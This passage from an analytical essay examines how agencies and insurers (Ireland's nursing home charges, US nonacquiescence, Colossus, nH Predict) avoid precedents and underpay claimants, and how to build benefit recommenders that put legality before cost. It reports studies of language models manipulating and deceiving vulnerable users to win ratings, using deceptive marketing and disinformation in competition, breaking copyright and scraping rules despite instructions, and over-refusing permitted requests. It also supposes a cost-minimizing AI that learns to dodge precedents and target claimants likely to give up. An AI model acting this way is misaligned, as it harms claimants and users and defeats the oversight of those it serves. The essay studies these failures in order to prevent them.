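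Better evidence comes from outside the courts. In 2010 Ireland's Ombudsman found that health boards had failed in their duties under the 1970 Act in the kind of case complained about. In 2013 another investigation recommended payments of €130,000 and €38,000 to two families. The health service paid but rejected the finding.

Attorney General Rossa Fanning reviewed the strategy in February 2023 and defended it as "justifiable and reasonable", according to The Journal's *Legal strategy pursued by Govt on nursing home fees was 'sound'* (2023). He concluded that the state had a genuine defence to the claims and that the health department had "acted prudently" in settling them instead of risking a test case that could have provoked many more, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government publishes AG report on Nursing Home Charges*. In his view, the public interest included the interests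 of taxpayers and of people who depend on public services today. The prime minister, Leo Varadkar, had already called the approach a "legitimate legal strategy".

Fanning also thought it absurd to object to the secrecy, since every litigant has a strategy and keeps it confidential. That is true of private litigants. The Labour leader, Ivana Bacik, replied in Echo Live's *Explained* that the pattern would be perfectly legitimate for a company but was not appropriate for the state. O'Connell stated the objection in his title, *Nursing home charges report conflates public interest with public purse*.

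The most detailed criticism came from Fintan Butler, who had worked for the Ombudsman. In The Irish Times' *Attorney General does not address question at heart of nursing home controversy* (2023), he argued that Fanning had answered the wrong question. Fanning explained that the state had never promised to pay for people who chose a private home, but the dispute was about people who could not get a public bed. Butler also objected that the strategy compensated the few who could sue, left out everyone else and kept the courts from deciding what the Act meant.

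Butler's argument is stronger. Fanning may well be right that the state would have won, but then a test case would have ended the claims for good. If the state would have lost, thousands of people had a right to money that the strategy kept from them. Simon Harris, the health minister in 2017, defended the strategy on more democratic grounds, saying that parliament had voted in 2006 for a refund scheme covering public homes but not private ones. That vote shows what parliament wanted to refund, but it doesn't settle what the 1970 Act had already required.

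The state's position was weaker on a disability allowance that it had withheld from about 12,000 people in residential care. Fanning found that withholding it had no basis in law between 1983 and 1996, according to The Irish Times' *Nursing home charges advice ‘sound, accurate and appropriate’, Attorney General concludes* (2023). He still concluded that the state had no legal duty to pay it retrospectively.

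### American agencies that lose and carry on

Even a ruling may not help the people who did not sue. Some US agencies obey an appeal court's judgment in the case they lost but do not apply it to other people's later claims. This is called nonacquiescence. *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies* (Estreicher and Revesz, 1989) traces it back to the 1920s at the IRS.

The best-known conflict arose in the early 1980s, when the Social Security Administration was trying to reduce the number of people on disability benefits. Appeal courts had ruled that it could not stop someone's benefit without proof that her medical condition had changed, but the agency told its staff to disregard those rulings. A claimant who could afford to go to court would probably win, while one with the same illness who did not sue lost her income. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western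 states, ordered the agency to stop disregarding the rulings in those states, though the Supreme Court later set that decision aside on other grounds.

The United States has several regional appeal courts, and none binds the others. Estreicher and Revesz think an agency should be free to ignore a ruling by a court in another region. Otherwise, if three courts upheld its policy and a fourth rejected it, the agency would have to abandon the policy everywhere.

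Ignoring the court that will hear the claimant's own appeal is harder to justify, but Estreicher and Revesz give some reasons for allowing it. A court can reconsider its ruling only in another case, which usually requires the agency to apply the rejected policy to someone. Following different rules in different regions is also expensive. Social Security relied on about 15,000 state officials, who made some two million disability decisions a year, and it would have had to train and supervise them differently depending on where they worked.

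Estreicher and Revesz weigh this against the unfairness to people who cannot afford an appeal. They compare it to a court telling a litigant that she can buy the law that will govern her case, and that better law costs more. They conclude that an agency may defy its own reviewing court only temporarily, while the law is unsettled and the agency is reasonably trying to change the courts' minds. It must give way if every appeal court has ruled against it and the Supreme Court keeps declining to step in.

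Diller and Morawetz (1990), in *Intracircuit Nonacquiescence and the Breakdown of the Rule of Law*, argued that even this allowed too much, because it would encourage agencies to violate the separation of powers and claimants' rights to due process and equal protection. Estreicher and Revesz (1990), in *The Uneasy Case Against Intracircuit Nonacquiescence*, replied that their critics were treating agencies like lower courts, although Congress had made agencies the main policymakers under the statutes they administer. That reply is weaker today because their original article relied partly on *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

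The condition that the agency be trying to get the law settled is useful outside the United States too. Australia's Human Services department would have failed it, because it neither followed the tribunal decisions nor appealed them. Unlike an appeal court's ruling, those decisions did not bind it in other cases, but that was a reason to appeal rather than ignore hundreds of them. Ireland would also have failed, because it designed its strategy to avoid a ruling.

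### What a recommender would notice

A recommender that scores cases one at a time would give the agency with the unlawful formula reasonable-looking advice. If a hearing costs £5,000 and the claimant with the lawyer is certain to persist, contesting her claim costs £6,050 on average, so the recommender advises paying her £1,500. If the claimant without a lawyer is only 20% likely to persist, contesting her claim costs £1,030 on average, so it advises contesting. An agency trying to protect its formula would make the same choices, although the recommender has no information about the formula's other victims.

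An auditor could read all 100 concessions and find nothing wrong, because the 19,900 people who have not sued do not appear in those files. Changing the objective from cost to the lawful outcome would help the claimant without a lawyer, but not the people who never sued, as long as the program assesses only the cases it is given. Someone would have to group the concessions by legal point and count how many other people the same formula affects. A rule that sends repeated concessions to a senior official is one way to make that happen.

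A recommender that minimizes spending across the whole portfolio could start avoiding precedents without being told to, and that might be worse. If its data showed that payments jumped after past rulings, or if it tested its advice on simulated future caseloads, it could learn that paying certain claimants early keeps total spending down. One built on a language model might suggest the strategy immediately, because lawyers have been writing about it for fifty years. Officials have used the strategy without a recommender, but there seems to be no public example of a government recommender doing this so far.

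Planning further ahead would not necessarily help. A ten-year budget discourages a government from delaying a payment that will grow with interest, but it also increases the value of avoiding a precedent, because more people will be underpaid over ten years than over one. If the AI's builders think to include the expected cost of a scandal like Robodebt, avoiding a precedent becomes less attractive.

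Such a system might give advice that looks odd. It might recommend offering more than a claimant had asked for, or raising an offer in the week before a disclosure deadline. It might also recommend paying every claimant who has a good lawyer while fighting those without one on the same point. A lawyer who handled only one of the cases would not see any of this.

### When settling without a ruling is proper

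A claimant who is owed money should not have to wait two years so that other people can have a precedent. Attorney General Fanning was right at least on this point. He called settlement the opposite of "dragging plaintiffs through the courts", and in the Meath Chronicle's *Legal strategy on nursing home charges is ‘appropriate’, says Attorney General* he found it surprising that people criticized the state for it. If the claimant wants to settle, the public body should pay her.

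Paying the claimant does not prevent the public body from helping the others. It can correct everyone's payments without a ruling if it accepts that its formula was wrong, or defend the formula in another case if it honestly believes it is lawful. The settlement becomes objectionable when the body does neither and keeps using the formula on people who have not sued.

Some cases are also poor test cases. If the claimant's dates are in dispute, the court may decide the case on those and never reach the legal question. If she has no lawyer, the judges may hear only one side argued properly and make a rule that hurts later claimants. The body can reasonably settle such cases and look for a better one. But officials who expect to lose can find a flaw in any test case, so a body that has rejected five in a row as unsuitable is probably avoiding a ruling.

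A settlement may reveal a claimant's medical history, and she may have good reason to keep her name out of the newspapers. The public body can protect her by withholding her name while publishing the legal point and the share of the claim that it paid. Keeping the legal point secret mostly protects the body, and in Ireland the purpose was to discourage other people from suing.

A government might really be unable to afford to lose. A bill of €7 billion would have meant cuts or higher taxes for people who had done nothing wrong, and Fanning was entitled to worry about them. But such a government can ask parliament to cap or spread the payments, within constitutional limits. The people who lose money would then know it and could vote accordingly. The *State Litigation Principles* (2023), from Ireland's Office of the Attorney General, appeared four months after Fanning's report, too late to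 help anyone whose claim had already expired.

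## What software adds to a bad target

Officials delayed payments and avoided precedents without advice from software, so a program with the same target might only do the same things at lower cost. But officials rarely do everything that would improve their results against a target. Home Office staff with a win-rate target, for example, sometimes ran a weak case because withdrawing it was more work. Knowing what held officials back helps in judging what software adds.

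### Rewards for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its staff respond strongly to bonuses. In their model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose an agency's lawyer is content to work 35 hours a week for her salary and does not mind how she spends them. She spends t₁ hours preparing hearings, which shows up in the agency's savings, and t₂ hours checking whether the claims are owed, which does not. With a bonus of b for each hour's worth of measured results, she earns:

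pay = salary + b × t₁, where t₁ + t₂ = 35

If b is zero, she has no reason to refuse when her manager asks for 15 hours of checking. If b is £1, every hour she moves from checking to hearings earns her £1 and she gives up nothing, so she stops checking. The agency could remove this incentive by paying the same for checking, but it cannot measure checking, so if it needs both tasks done, the best bonus is zero.

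This is the extreme case, in which she has no preference between the two tasks. Real lawyers usually care about getting the law right. If an hour of checking is worth £20 to her in professional pride, a £10 bonus won't stop her checking, but a £30 bonus will.

### Hospital targets in England

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what happened when missing a target had serious consequences. In the early 2000s, the government rated each English hospital trust from zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. It publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

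Waiting times fell "sharply and steadily", according to the writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE. But Bevan and Hood also found gaming of the targets. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision. About a third of ambulance services "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes.

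In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, also from 2006, Bevan and Hood pointed out that a government whose targets are met cannot tell which of four things has happened. All may be well, performance may have worsened wherever nobody measured it, staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone may have falsified the data. A minister whose agency reports a savings rate of 84% faces the same uncertainty.

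Patients want to wait less, so the fall in waiting times is still a real success. It shows that a target can work when the measure is close to the goal. The amount an agency avoids paying is a much less direct measure of whether the outcome was lawful, so there is less reason to expect a target for it to do good.

### What changes when a program pursues the target

Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem arises because people's attention is scarce. A program can look for savings and check the law on the same file with almost no extra computation, so it can do one without neglecting the other. But the remedy of a fixed wage doesn't carry over to a program, because an optimizer must have an objective. If that objective leaves out legality, the program gives up legality wherever that saves money.

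Software also applies its rule to every case. If a manager tells 200 officials to be tougher on claims without a medical report, some will forget, and others will ring the doctor because they feel sorry for the claimant. Each exception helps a claimant, and a program makes such exceptions only if its builders provide for them.

Software can also use patterns that no official would notice to find people who are likely to give up. Take 30 claimants like type A in the invented caseload, who are owed £10,000 each and whom the agency nearly always loses to at a hearing. This time, 20 are certain to persist and ten have a persistence of 85%, so the average is 95%. An official who knows only the average expects to spend £10,450 on contesting each claim, so concedes them all. A program that can identify the ten, perhaps from missed deadlines or the length of their letters, calculates a cost of £9,350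 for each of them and advises contesting.

The agency saves £6,500 in total. On average, between two and three of the ten claimants lose the £10,000 they are owed, and most of that money goes on hearings. Better prediction has made the outcome worse for claimants, although the objective has not changed.

Managers can also change a program without telling anyone who handles the cases. To make 200 officials cut their offers by 2%, a manager has to give an instruction, which an official can question, leak or produce at an inquiry. If the officials rely on a program's recommendations, one engineer can change a weight and the lawyers will just see slightly lower figures. The figures can also fall unintentionally if the engineer retrains the program on last year's cheaper settlements.

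Shame is harder to compare between officials and software. An official may refuse to send a misleading letter because she would have to defend it to her colleagues. A simple scoring program has no such restraint. Developers train modern language models to be honest, which may make the models refuse some requests that a frightened junior official would carry out, but further tuning for results can weaken that training.

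### Models that learn to exploit their objective

Much of the research on this concerns programming tasks, where a model passes the tests without doing the task. Two studies from 2025 cover situations closer to dealing with claimants.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated users on tasks such as giving personal advice and making bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

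An auditor who read a random 50 of those conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. The models had instructions to stay truthful in both tasks.

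Neither study involved legal claims or real people, and both used fairly small models, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a current recommender would behave. But the same mechanism would apply if an agency tuned its letters and telephone scripts to increase the share of claimants who accept an offer or drop an appeal. The tuning would reward whatever worked on the most anxious claimants.

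### Colossus and the Allstate settlement

Insurers have used software to value claims since the 1990s. Colossus, which the American insurer Allstate adopted in 1995 and 1996, helps adjusters to put a figure on pain and suffering after car accidents. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which includes Allstate's agreement with the state regulators, describes how it works:

- The adjuster enters the medical details, and about 10,000 rules turn them into "trauma severity points".
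- A curve converts the points into a range of dollar amounts.
- Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tunes" the curve by fitting it to recent settlements in each of 119 regions.

The choice of settlements used to tune the software therefore matters a great deal. Suppose ten recent claims have the same severity, and nine settled for $10,000 and one for $30,000. The average is $12,000. If someone leaves out the $30,000 settlement as unusual, the average falls to $10,000, and so does the guide for every similar claim in the region. In *Low Ball*, the Consumer Federation of America (2012) alleged that insurers could use this kind of selection to underpay claims.

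Even honest tuning could lower the program's valuations without anyone ordering a reduction. If adjusters settled for 5% less than the program's valuation on average, and each tuning treated those settlements as the new going rate, ten rounds would cut the valuations by 40%, ignoring inflation.

Regulators spent 18 months looking for such problems at Allstate. Their examiner reviewed more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million claims, and interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees. Allstate had begun redesigning its claims process because its payments were rising faster than inflation and faster than the industry's, so cutting costs was plainly one of its aims. But the regulators did not identify institutional underpayment and found no evidence of improper selection or tuning. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the program had been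 a "black box" and that the examination had found some irregularities in its use.

Regulators had planned to review individual claim files in a third phase of the examination but decided that this was unnecessary, so they made no finding about whether any particular person received too little. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $10 million, which Insurance Journal (2010) reported as a settlement with 45 states. The money went to the regulators, mostly to train examiners in reviewing claims software, and none went to claimants.

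Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to follow a set sampling method when tuning it, and to audit its use. It promised not to reward adjusters for settling above or below the program's figure. This promise closely follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, because it removes the bonus from the one result that is easy to measure. But the promise does not affect the curve, which could still fall even if every adjuster earned a flat salary.

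### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's software is closer to benefits work. Private companies run Medicare Advantage, part of the American public health insurance programme for older people, and must cover the basic care that traditional Medicare covers. They can save a lot by moving patients out of nursing homes. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

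UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the program compares each patient with about six million others. Potter, a critic of the industry, also describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage.

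The complaint alleges that patients who appealed these denials won about 90% of the time, but that only 0.2% appealed. If both figures are right, the insurer would pay an average of about $26 after appeals for each $14,650 stay it wrongly refused.

The 90% covers only denials that patients appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it is not the program's error rate, although it has circulated as one. Potter also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, when patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in ten. Federal inspectors reviewed a sample of denials from 2019, including those that nobody had appealed, and found that 13% of the refused requests for prior approval should have succeeded. The error rate for nH Predict might be much higher than either figure, but nobody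 has published a comparable sample.

Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the target turned the forecast into a rule for staff, whatever the software's designers intended.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only doctors refuse coverage, that they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria and that they do not rely on nH Predict. It says the nurses and therapists who coordinate care can approve a stay but not refuse one, and that they use the program to plan patients' discharge and help choose the next review date. Even on this account, the date could matter, because a doctor can end coverage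 only in a case that reaches her, and an earlier review gives her an earlier chance to do so.

UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of requests for prior approval of care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Senate findings in a document from the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The company began using nH Predict in July 2019, but these figures do not establish the program's effect on denials. They mostly cover decisions about admission, while the lawsuit concerns stays that UnitedHealth cut short. They also include types of hospital where the company says it does not use the program.

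No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's development goals, projected savings from buying naviHealth, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved. The company did not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules.

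UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies all liability and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and an expected trial-ready date of about December 2027. Those dates may move, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

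In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients argue that they overpaid for insurance that did not include the review they were promised. UnitedHealth's new defence to this claim is the "filed rate" doctrine, which can stop customers from challenging a price that a company has filed with a regulator.

### From insurers to public bodies

Colossus is a poor guide to a benefits agency's motives. Unlike Allstate and UnitedHealth, the agency has no shareholders, and its officials don't keep what it saves. Bargaining is also more acceptable over an injury claim than over a benefit, because pain and suffering has no fixed price, whereas a statute usually sets the amount of a benefit.

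Its method transfers more easily. An agency that tuned its offers to past settlements would face the same choice about which settlements to include, and the same risk that each year's discounts would lower the next year's offers.

The Medicare Advantage example applies more fully to public bodies because public law defines what the patients are owed, and many ill people do not appeal. A public body might be under less pressure to exploit the lack of appeals, but its claimants also have fewer alternatives. Someone claiming social security cannot switch to another agency the way a dissatisfied UnitedHealth customer can choose another plan the following year.

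### Whether professionals correct the advice

Public bodies usually answer these worries by keeping a person in charge of the decision. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this safeguard in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%, so wrong suggestions often misled them too.

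Civil servants may be more sceptical. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a hypothetical case with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. But they had unusual reason to be careful, because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The result also shows only that they did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, and people can follow an expert's bad advice too.

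Neither experiment gave participants a caseload or a target. A lawyer with 60 files to clear can approve a recommendation in a minute, but might need an hour to justify overriding it. If her manager also counts the overrides, she may approve recommendations even when she doubts them.

A lawyer's review of the software's advice is weakest where claimants most need it. When a recommender advises contesting a type B claim, the lawyer opens a file with a muddled letter and no medical report, and the advice looks right because she has the same incomplete evidence as the program. She is much more likely to catch an error visible in the file, such as a repealed rule or a payment entered twice. To catch a mistake on a type B claim, she would need time and a reason to look for evidence that nobody had sent.

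### The case for using software anyway

Human decisions can be just as hard to examine. An official who trims an offer because the claimant sounded desperate usually leaves no record of that reason. A recommender can record the documents it used, its advice and the version of the program that gave it. If somebody lowers a weight without announcing it, a proper log will show the change.

An auditor can also give a program the same file twice and change only whether the claimant has a lawyer. If the advice changes from concede to contest, that difference caused the change. Officials are much harder to test this way, because they remember the first file or realize that someone is testing them.

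Staff are inconsistent too, and a claimant's payment should not depend on who handles her claim. The regulators who examined Allstate concluded that claims software can significantly benefit the public through greater objectivity and efficiency. Their own work partly supports this, since few examiners could have analysed two million claims if adjusters' reasoning had gone unrecorded.

These advantages depend on who can use them, since a log that only the agency can read will help an honest manager but not a claimant. The regulators agreed to keep the material from the Allstate examination confidential, and Lokken's family needed more than two years of litigation to get an order for documents about the purpose of nH Predict.

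Consistency is valuable only if the rule is right. If five of an agency's 50 officials misread a regulation, about one claimant in ten suffers, and the difference between their decisions and their colleagues' may alert someone to the mistake. If the recommender misreads it, it gives the same wrong advice on every affected claim, so there is no difference to notice. But once somebody finds the mistake, the agency can correct the recommender in a day and search its records for everyone it owes money.

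## Objectives that put the lawful outcome first

Correcting a recommender's misreading of a regulation doesn't change its objective. In the invented caseload, a recommender that minimizes cost contests all 30 type B claims, which the agency owes, and it would do so even if it read every statute perfectly. Its builders could penalize such advice, limit how often the recommender gives it, or prohibit it. They could also base the advice on the likely ruling, restrict the sums that the agency may offer, or send some cases to a lawyer.

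### A fine for contesting an owed claim

The smallest change is to add a fine, F, to the cost calculation whenever the program advises contesting an owed claim. Nobody pays this fine. It only makes contesting score worse:

cost of contesting an owed claim = s(pV + K) + F

For a type B claim, contesting costs £1,500 without the fine and conceding costs £10,000, so the fine must exceed £8,500 to change the advice. If the same claim were for £50,000, contesting would cost £5,100 and the fine would have to exceed £44,900. A fixed fine therefore fails for large debts, because the saving from acting illegally grows with the debt. With a fine of £9,000, the program would concede claims like type B up to about £10,500 and contest larger ones.

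A fine equal to the whole claim avoids this only if the program assigns a probability of 100% to the agency owing the money. If it assigns a probability of q, the expected fine is qF, and it concedes a type B claim only when q is above £8,500/F. With a £10,000 fine, q must be above 85%, while with a £30,000 fine, 29% is enough. Whoever sets the fine therefore also sets a standard of proof, probably without realizing it.

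Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong way to enforce a non-negotiable requirement, partly because lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. If an engineer cut the penalty from £9,000 to £8,000, the agency would again oppose all 30 type B claimants, but the change log would show only a new setting.

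### A cap on the share of owed claims contested

The builders could instead minimize cost subject to a limit, such as contesting no more than 10% of owed claims, or six of the 60. No fixed fine would produce this result, because the program contests all 30 type B claims if the fine is below £8,500 and none if it is above.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a simple mathematical example, and they also tested it by training a model that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried hit this target, although the largest was about a million times the smallest. An adaptive method, the Lagrangian approach, hit it with 15 of 20 settings. It raises the penalty while the model is below the target and lowers it when the model is above it.

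A fixed penalty can still work if it applies only beyond the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses such a penalty to train language models and derives a bound on how far the trained model can exceed the limit. In the caseload, a £9,000 charge for each owed claim the program contests after the sixth would stop it at six.

The trouble is that the program takes all six from Type B, the only owed claims that are cheaper to contest than to concede, and saves £51,000. As a result, one in five of the people without a lawyer has to fight for money the agency owes them, while nobody with a lawyer does. A program that could predict which claimants would persist would pick the six most likely to give up.

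In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem they call "safety compensation". Suppose a score above zero means that a model's answer is unsafe, and two answers score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. One experiment started with a model that passed on average while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but penalizing each unsafe answer separately did. An agency would make the same mistake if it only required settlements to be right on average. It could pay £15,000 to a man with a good lawyer and £5,000 to a woman without one, when it owed each £10,000.

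Separate caps for people with and without lawyers would spread the wrongs more evenly, but a cost-minimizing program would still use up each cap. A 10% error rate may be a reasonable tolerance for an agency that is trying to make no errors, but writing it into the objective allows the program to make six errors deliberately.

### Asking first whether the claim is owed

A hard constraint is a condition that a recommendation must meet whatever the cost. Here the agency must concede every owed claim, and cost matters only in choosing among lawful options. With perfect knowledge, the agency would concede types A and B and contest C and D. It would spend £742,000, and all 60 people would get their money.

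Suppose instead that a classifier decides which claims are owed, and correctly classifies 90% of the owed claims and 90% of the others. If the agency follows it, the agency contests six of the 60 claims it owes and pays three of the 30 type C claims, which it doesn't owe. If the six wrongly contested claims are split equally between types A and B, about three people never get what they are owed, compared with 27 under the cheapest policy. The total cost is £742,300, which is so close to the cost with perfect knowledge that the errors would not be noticeable in the accounts.

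An equal split is optimistic, because evidence is more likely to be missing from type B files. If all six errors fall on type B, the classifier is still 90% accurate for owed claims, but it misjudges one in five people without a lawyer and nobody with one. Five or six people then go unpaid. The agency also spends £28,500 less, so a manager watching the budget would see no problem.

The program therefore needs a third answer for files that do not contain enough information to tell. The agency can then ask the claimant's doctor for the missing report before anyone recommends a hearing.

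A hard constraint also gives managers who want to save money a reason to adjust the classifier. If they raise the probability at which a claim counts as owed from 50% to 80%, the agency will contest more owed claims even though the constraint hasn't changed. Publishing the threshold would at least let outsiders object to it.

### Ranking legality above cost

Computer scientists have a formal version of "legality first, cost second", called lexicographic optimization after the way a dictionary orders words. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed methods by which a program can learn such a ranking through trial and error. The program first keeps only the actions whose score on the top objective is within a small tolerance, τ, of the best:

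keep action a if Q₁(a) ≥ max Q₁ − τ

Q₁ is the score on the first objective. Among the actions it keeps, the program then picks the best on the second.

Suppose Q₁ is the chance that a recommendation is lawful, and a claim is 60% likely to be owed. Conceding scores 0.6 and contesting scores 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.1, only conceding remains an option. With a tolerance of 0.2, both remain and cost decides between them, so the agency contests the claim if it resembles type B. The tolerance therefore determines how much legal doubt is enough to let cost decide.

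Unlike a constraint, a ranking doesn't require anyone to know in advance how much legality is achievable. If an agency demands at most two wrongly contested claims and one wrongly paid claim, there may be no available program that meets both limits. A program that ranks legality first gets as close to the lawful outcome as it can. But unless the ranking tolerates small losses in legality, the program would spend £50,000 on expert reports to become 0.1% more certain about a £500 claim.

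Skalse and colleagues prove that their methods find the right ranking under certain conditions, including a tolerance smaller than a gap that nobody can generally measure beforehand. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the few existing approaches as heuristics without theoretical guarantees. These limits matter less for a recommender that handles one claim at a time, because it has only three courses to compare. Ordinary code can remove the unlawful ones and choose among the rest without trial-and-error learning.

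### Law-following AI, and why an instruction is not a constraint

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be designed to refuse to act illegally, even when the people they serve order them to. It focuses mainly on constitutional and criminal law, and on systems that can do any computer work as well as a human expert, which are more capable than a benefits recommender.

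Governments often have immunity from lawsuits, and officials do not usually pay damages themselves, so the threat of being sued restrains a public body less than a company. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about how well liability would control private companies' AI, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI less than it deters human officials. The threat is weaker still in benefits cases, because claimants who give up never sue.

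Two 2026 benchmarks suggest that telling a language model to obey the law is not enough to ensure that it does. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and slide decks from a pool that was half free to use and half under copyright. When the instructions did not mention copyright, the models chose a protected picture in about 38% to 50% of runs. When the instructions told them to respect copyright, they still chose one in about 10% to 25%. Human volunteers did about as badly as the better models when copyright was not mentioned, but their rate fell to between zero and 7% when they were reminded of it.

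Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations, and in about 45 the model had never opened the file information that stated the copyright status. In some others, it assumed that a picture was cleared for use because it was in the project folder. A recommender that treated the council's savings limit as lawful because it was in the manual would make much the same assumption.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six models by asking them to copy content from 1,626 popular websites that prohibit automated copying. Given only the task, five of the six obeyed the prohibition less than 5% of the time. Adding the full text of the site's rules and a strong legal warning raised compliance to between 14% and 86%, depending on the model. When the instructions said to ignore the rules, one model refused almost everything, including 98.5% of requests for sites that had no prohibition.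 Similarly, a recommender that told an agency to concede every claim would wrong no claimant, but the agency would pay every type C claim.

Breaking a website's terms is less serious than withholding a benefit, and newer models have replaced those in both studies. But a hard constraint has to hold every time, and a compliance rate of 86% falls short of that. The builders should therefore enforce the constraint with ordinary code outside the model. Once the model has marked a claim as owed, the code removes "contest" from the list of options, and no instruction to save money can put it back. The code can't correct a claim that the model has marked wrongly.

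### Following the likely ruling

An agency that follows a rule like HMRC's, based on whether it expects to win, would concede type A cases and contest types B and C. If it also contests type D, where its chance of winning is exactly 50%, the result is the same as under the cheapest policy, and 27 people never receive what they are owed.

The rule has one advantage over minimizing cost. It ignores how likely a claimant is to persist, so it protects a claimant with a strong case and a good lawyer even if the agency thinks she may give up.

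It could also protect type B if the agency forecast a different hearing. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what a law-following system may assume when it predicts a court's decision, and they rule out assuming that someone bribes the judge, hides evidence or lies under oath. They compare this to American federal judges, who sometimes have to guess how a state's highest court would rule. It would be improper for them to base the guess on which state judge is easy to bribe.

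A claimant's lack of a lawyer has no bearing on what the agency owes, even though it involves no misconduct. The program could therefore predict what the tribunal would decide if it had all the evidence and both sides had competent lawyers. Since types A and B differ only in whether the claimant has a lawyer, the agency's predicted chance of winning against type B falls from 70% to 10%, and it concedes. But most of these hearings never took place, so the agency has little to check the forecasts against. And if nobody has ever challenged a rule, as with the council's savings limit, there are no rulings to predict from.

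### Offering only what a tribunal could award

The agency owes each type B claimant £10,000 or, if the tribunal is right, nothing. Limiting settlements to sums that a tribunal could lawfully award would stop the agency from offering the nine who persist £4,000 just before their hearings.

On its own, this limit leaves both the agency and the claimants worse off. The agency would contest all nine claims at an extra cost of £1,000 each, and each claimant would give up a guaranteed £4,000 for a hearing worth £3,000 on average. The limit helps these claimants only if the agency also has to ask whether it owes the claim.

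An objective that puts the lawful outcome first is more useful when the law allows several figures. Suppose a disability award could be £6,000, £8,000 or £10,000, with chances of 20%, 30% and 50% respectively, depending on how the tribunal assesses the claimant's condition. A program that minimizes costs would always offer £6,000, which is lawful but the least likely award. Its builders could instead make it offer the most likely award, or allow a lower one only when the two are about equally likely.

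### Referring open questions and repeated concessions

A program should not guess the answer for type D. It can group the ten appeals and send the question to a lawyer, who can bring the test case that saves the agency £18,000.

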